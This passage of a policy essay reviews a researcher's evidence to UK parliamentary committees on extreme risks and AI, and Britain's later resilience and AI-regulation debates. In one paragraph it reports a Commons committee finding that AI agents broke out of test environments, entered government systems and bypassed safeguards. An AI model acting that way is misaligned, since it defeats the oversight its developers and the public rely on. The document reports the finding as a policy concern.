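Much of the criticism of the government's approach came from people other than Beard. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Lord Harris, who had spoken to the APPG about power cuts, made the same complaint. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, wanted wider consultation. The proposal to plan around consequences, such as a loss of power, also came more from other witnesses than from Beard, including the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Sir Oliver Letwin. Stephen Cave, who runs another Cambridge research centre and appeared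 beside Beard, had also argued for starting from the outcomes that the country wants to avoid.

The committee cited Beard mainly on foresight, for warning about hype and advising that such work be transparent, open to challenge and diverse. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk highlighted this citation in its own account and noted that the Chief Risk Officer and the longer time span had appeared in recent reports by several groups of researchers.

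Two of the committee's twelve members had ties to CSER. Lord Rees co-founded it, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, was an affiliate who declared the interest at Beard's hearing. Hilton had also worked for Rees on the campaign to set up the committee. These ties make the citation weaker evidence that Beard persuaded anyone new, but they do little to discredit the recommendations, since Vallance and Ricketts reached similar views from inside government.

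### What changed afterwards

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers said they agreed with "the spirit" of the committee's report. This committed them to very little, but officials did revise the NSRA that year. In the Resilience Framework of December 2022, the UK Government said the new process would cover a longer period, use several scenarios for each risk, consider slow-moving risks and interdependencies, and bring in outside challenge. These changes are close to what Beard and the other witnesses had wanted.

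In the 2023 National Risk Register, the government said it now assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years but still assessed attacks over two. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, answering for the government in the January 2023 debate on the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), said the main focus was the next five years. The move to five years was a modest change, since officials had used roughly that period before 2019. The government published a new biosecurity strategy in June 2023.

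In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis for slow-moving risks such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. This partly answers Beard's first criticism, but it does not cover sudden disasters that are unlikely in any five-year period. The committee had wanted officials to assess these over 15 years.

The government has made the least progress on oversight. The committee wanted an independent body that could audit departments, because it doubted that a minister or an agency could make the Treasury pay for prevention. The Head of Resilience has the weaker role of guiding good practice and encouraging departments to follow standards. In its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the government also cited a single Cabinet committee for resilience. The Lords had asked for a committee of this kind in 2021, after ministers suspended the previous one.

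A second Lords committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. It found that most resilience plans are out of date because they still deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, when several may happen together or set each other off. Beard had said much the same about the NSRA almost six years earlier. The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, the kind of solution the earlier committee had thought too weak.

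### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Beard and their colleagues wanted government to listen to more outsiders, who might include themselves. In the same month as the 2021 report, two researchers in their field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp, Beard's colleague at CSER, questioned whether the field had earned a role in advising government. Kemp had contributed evidence to the same inquiry.

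In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach. This combines the hope that technology will transform humanity with the view that we should maximise total wellbeing and give enormous weight to the distant future. Most people do not hold these views, but they influence which disasters researchers worry about and what those researchers would sacrifice to prevent them. Someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake may accept mass surveillance or emergency powers that most citizens would refuse. Cremer and Kemp concluded that a small, unrepresentative group should not make such choices for everyone, and wanted the field to become more diverse and democratic.

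In their submission, Avin and four colleagues defined existential risk partly as the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this definition, somebody has to decide what is desirable. They showed some awareness of this problem, since they also asked the Lords to consider how policies on extreme risk could win authentic support across society.

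Beard's process answers part of the criticism. A diverse group is less likely to share one set of assumptions, and critics can see from a published record whose assumptions prevailed. But Beard wanted diversity mainly because different people know different things. Farmers and nurses might join the group because they can spot problems that officials miss, yet officials would still choose the question, invite the participants and decide what to do with the answer. Anyone they left out could complain and hope to be invited next time, but Cremer and Kemp were asking for a share in the decision itself.

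Lord Bird's proposed citizens' assembly comes closer to that, because its members would have supplied information and also agreed the country's goals. But an assembly would still consist of living people, who might vote to spend the money on themselves. Anyone who wants both democracy and protection for future generations has to accept that risk or limit what the living may decide. Beard did not choose between these options in evidence to the Lords.

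## What Beard asked government to do about AI

By the January 2021 hearing, Beard had been advising Parliament on AI for more than three years. In October 2017 they sent evidence to a different House of Lords committee, which was studying AI, with input from three colleagues at CSER and two researchers elsewhere. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) argued that peers should consider who would gain from AI as well as how much there was to gain. Beard also warned that future advances could pose a catastrophic risk, and that government intervention could make matters worse as well as better.

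At the 2021 hearing, Beard made four points relevant to AI. Beard spent a minute or two on each, and described each problem better than what a minister should do about it.

### Attacks on people

Lord Rees asked whether AI would start an arms race between hackers and the people who defend against them. Beard told the House of Lords committee that this race had been going on for 30 or 40 years and that both sides would use whatever technology they had. But Beard saw the target shifting to people, who are often the weakest point in a secure system. Attackers could increasingly use AI to deceive them or to find out things they thought nobody knew.

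Beard did not say what government should do about this. To protect people who cannot tell a genuine message from a fake, it could, for instance, make banks delay suspicious payments or make AI companies stop their customers from impersonating others. Beard left open which industry should bear the cost.

Beard had already contributed to a longer report on the subject, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm over the next five years or so. CSER lists Beard as one of 26 authors, so the recommendations are the group's and not Beard's alone.

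Their argument about deception is mostly about cost. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or can study a single person and write something that person will believe, which takes hours. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to take over the studying and the writing, so that attackers could send convincing personal messages to huge numbers of people. They made four recommendations:

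- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI.
- AI researchers and engineers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, and should alert the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of this problem, such as computer security.
- A wider range of experts and affected people should join the discussion.

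Only the first recommendation is aimed directly at policymakers, and it calls for them to consult people, a modest request given the dangers the report describes. Brundage and colleagues left firmer measures to further research. These included monitoring the computing hardware AI needs, and offering a powerful system through a central service that can limit abuse instead of publishing the system.

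The forecast about deception has held up well. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs in October that criminals use deepfakes to defraud people and "nudification" tools to blackmail them. But people may no longer be the weakest point. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced AI, found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Brundage and colleagues also anticipated automated hacking, though Beard's answer to Lord Rees concentrated on deception.

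### Bridges without a settled science

Another peer, Lord Triesman, asked how well the country understood AI and how to teach people more about it. Stephen Cave, another witness, described a survey of about 1,000 people in which some 40% gave a fairly accurate account of AI and 25% said something about robots. Beard questioned the assumption that experts already had the knowledge and only needed to pass it on. Beard compared teaching people about AI with teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when scientists had some good ideas but did not really understand the subject.

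If anything, the comparison makes AI seem better understood than it is. By 1930 physicists had the main equations of quantum mechanics and could predict experiments accurately with them, even though they disagreed about what the equations meant. AI developers have nothing comparable for predicting how a large model will behave after training.

Beard asked experts for "a good dose of humility", which is hard to turn into policy. A government with that humility would presumably fund basic research, write rules it can easily revise, and employ people who can test AI systems for themselves. Beard specified none of these measures, but AISI now does such testing and, according to Narayan, has more than 100 technical specialists.

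When the committee asked each witness for one recommendation, Beard asked for engineers in AI and biotechnology to treat safety as part of the job. Beard gave the example of their father, Andrew Beard, who built bridges but never said he built "non-collapsing bridges", because everyone took it for granted that they would stand. Beard wondered why colleagues had to call their work "ethical AI" or "responsible innovation". Lord Mair, himself an engineer, agreed.

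Bridge-builders rely on more than good attitudes. They work under design codes, other engineers check their calculations, and they can face legal claims if a bridge fails. A government that wanted the same for AI would need similar arrangements. Beard mentioned none of them, and told the peers only that the change would take broad thinking and a willingness to say things that might sound political.

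The comparison has a serious problem because AI developers lack the settled science that bridge-builders have. An engineer can calculate the load a girder will bear before anyone makes it. AI developers train a system and then find out what it can do, and their tests cover only some of the situations that will arise in use. Telling them to be as responsible as bridge-builders gives them a duty without the knowledge they need to carry it out. Beard had made much the same point a few minutes earlier, saying that the science of AI was "nowhere near settled".

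Beard could reply that bridge-building did not always have settled standards either. When the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a gale in 1879, the inquiry found that its designer had made no special allowance for wind. The Board of Trade then set a wind pressure that new railway bridges had to withstand. On this view, AI is at an earlier stage of the same process, and developers can learn from their failures if they have to report them.

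Incident reporting is not yet mandatory for AI in Britain. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a group of MPs noted that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. They listed mandatory reporting among ten things missing from the UK's approach to AI safety.

The objection also supports a demand that Beard did not make. Nobody would let traffic onto a bridge if its engineer could not show that it would stand. The comparison therefore supports holding back an AI system until its developer can produce evidence that it is safe, which is a much stronger demand than a change in how engineers think. The Commons committee listed the lack of such evidence before release as another gap.

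### Will there be time to learn?

We can learn from collapses only if they are small enough to survive. Speakers at the APPG's AI safety event on 19 July 2018 disagreed about whether collapses would be that small. Beard was not on the panel, and none of the views that follow are Beard's.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been a deputy technology chief in the Obama White House, expected AI to stay narrow. Each system would be good at one well-defined task, such as driving or chess, and progress would be fairly steady, with no sudden "intelligence explosion". Society would then face a series of small shocks and could learn from each. According to CSER, he told policymakers to worry more about people building systems too complicated to understand or secure, and so losing control of them, than about machines seizing control. He was also more afraid of people using AI to attack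 and oppress each other than of machines doing so.

Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, thought there was a real chance that a general AI superior to humans would emerge within a few decades. He pointed out that newer systems can handle a far wider range of problems because they learn from raw data, without a person first breaking the problem into parts. He thought such systems would almost certainly harm humanity eventually if people made them arbitrarily powerful without learning to control them. He wanted more funding for research on control, and international coordination to avoid a race. He also wanted people to start asking when an AI might deserve moral concern.

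Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, spoke between them and was more concerned with inequality. She argued that AI would make individual workers easier to replace by reducing the value of skills they had spent years acquiring. In her write-up, Bryson (2018) mentioned two things in Bostrom's talk that she would have corrected if she had spoken after him.

Eight years later, Felten's forecast that AI systems would be narrow has proved wrong. The Commons committee defines frontier AI by one system's ability to serve many purposes, and Bostrom was right to expect that breadth. Felten's practical worries have held up better. He listed systems that people cannot reliably contain and criminals who use AI against other people, and Britain now faces both problems. But the committee also thinks that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks, which leaves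 less time to learn from small shocks than Felten had hoped.

Shahar Avin of CSER was more concerned with where a government could get a grip. He described four points of control:

- **Algorithms.** He thought regulation here was very unlikely to work, because ideas spread.
- **Hardware.** Computing power is much easier to regulate, because some countries have far more of it than others. Governments would first need to know much more about how people use it.
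- **Data.** Governments were already debating rules on the data that AI systems need, and many people thought they could do better.
- **Talent.** Governments can influence how the people who build AI are educated and employed, which is closer to their ordinary work.

Avin's doubts about algorithms look sound. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the Commons committee says these are difficult to control after release. Hardware is a better point of control, but mainly for countries that have a lot of it. Avin saw talent as Britain's strength but warned that skilled people can easily leave. The committee has the same concern about AISI, which depends on attracting skilled people.

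### Compassion instead of rules

One of the twelve chapters in Beard's *Existential Hope* is "Thinking Machines", in the part about how humanity got into its present trouble. Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, described the book as much more than an analysis of dangers such as disease, nuclear war and "rogue AI". According to Cherry, Beard's hope depends on courage, curiosity and compassion, and Beard distrusts heroic action and attempts to build a utopia. Cherry does not mention any policy on AI in the review.

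Beard said more about AI in *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, an interview that The Existential Hope Podcast published on 19 February 2026. According to the Foresight Institute, which produces the podcast, Beard argued that decisions about AI need input from a broad mix of people with real-world experience, not only from experts at the top. This is consistent with what Beard told the Lords about foresight. Beard also suggested that it may be safer to give AI compassion and curiosity about human values than a rigid list of rules.

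The second idea moves the emphasis from the engineer's character to the machine's. It is compatible with the bridge comparison, since a responsible engineer might well choose to build AI this way. It also makes sense because nobody can write rules that cover every situation a general-purpose system will meet. But it is much harder for an inspector to check whether a system is compassionate or has only learned to sound that way than to check whether it broke a rule, so a government that followed Beard's advice would need tests that nobody has yet perfected.

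### A law for others to copy

Beard's fourth point in 2021 was about technology regulation in general. Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary, had asked whether Brexit would affect Britain's ability to manage its risks. Beard answered that the EU gained influence by setting standards that companies elsewhere had to meet, so Britain would gain little by lowering its own. If Britain used its expertise to pass better laws faster than the EU could, others might copy them and European companies might want to meet British standards. Beard saw this as an opportunity but was "not convinced that is what is going to happen".

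The doubt was justified, because the UK still has no law on the safety of frontier AI, while the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (October 2026) described a government that presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

For now Britain relies on AISI, which is not a regulator and tests companies' models with their voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this arrangement does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. It called for legal powers to access models and to stop their release. It also proposed a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, the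 closest proposal in current British debate to the professional duty that Beard's comparison implies.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on 6 December 2026, less than three weeks after the committee reported. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, Constantin reported, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also quotes him as saying that managing AI was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. On the same programme, Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor who also co-founded CSER, called for a pause in AI training.

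Reynolds has found a weakness in Beard's argument. Companies follow a country's standards when they need its customers, and the firms that make most of the leading models are in the United States and China. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the government merely creates a regulator. That would be an example of what Beard warned about in 2017, a government intervention that makes the problem worse.

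But the same fear is also a reason to pass a law. If companies can withdraw AISI's access because they dislike a bill in Parliament, they can also withdraw it because they dislike AISI's findings. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is a narrower and more realistic aim than controlling how American companies train their models. It would work only if those companies would rather meet the terms than give up their British customers, and neither Byrne nor Reynolds can be sure they would.

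The government has meanwhile taken a smaller step, proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that consultation and detailed regulations will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government has asked Parliament for some of the powers that Reynolds says could drive the companies away.

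Britain may have a better chance of influence through diplomacy. It will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and the Commons committee is taking evidence on how Britain could use the presidency to help secure a global convention on AI safety.
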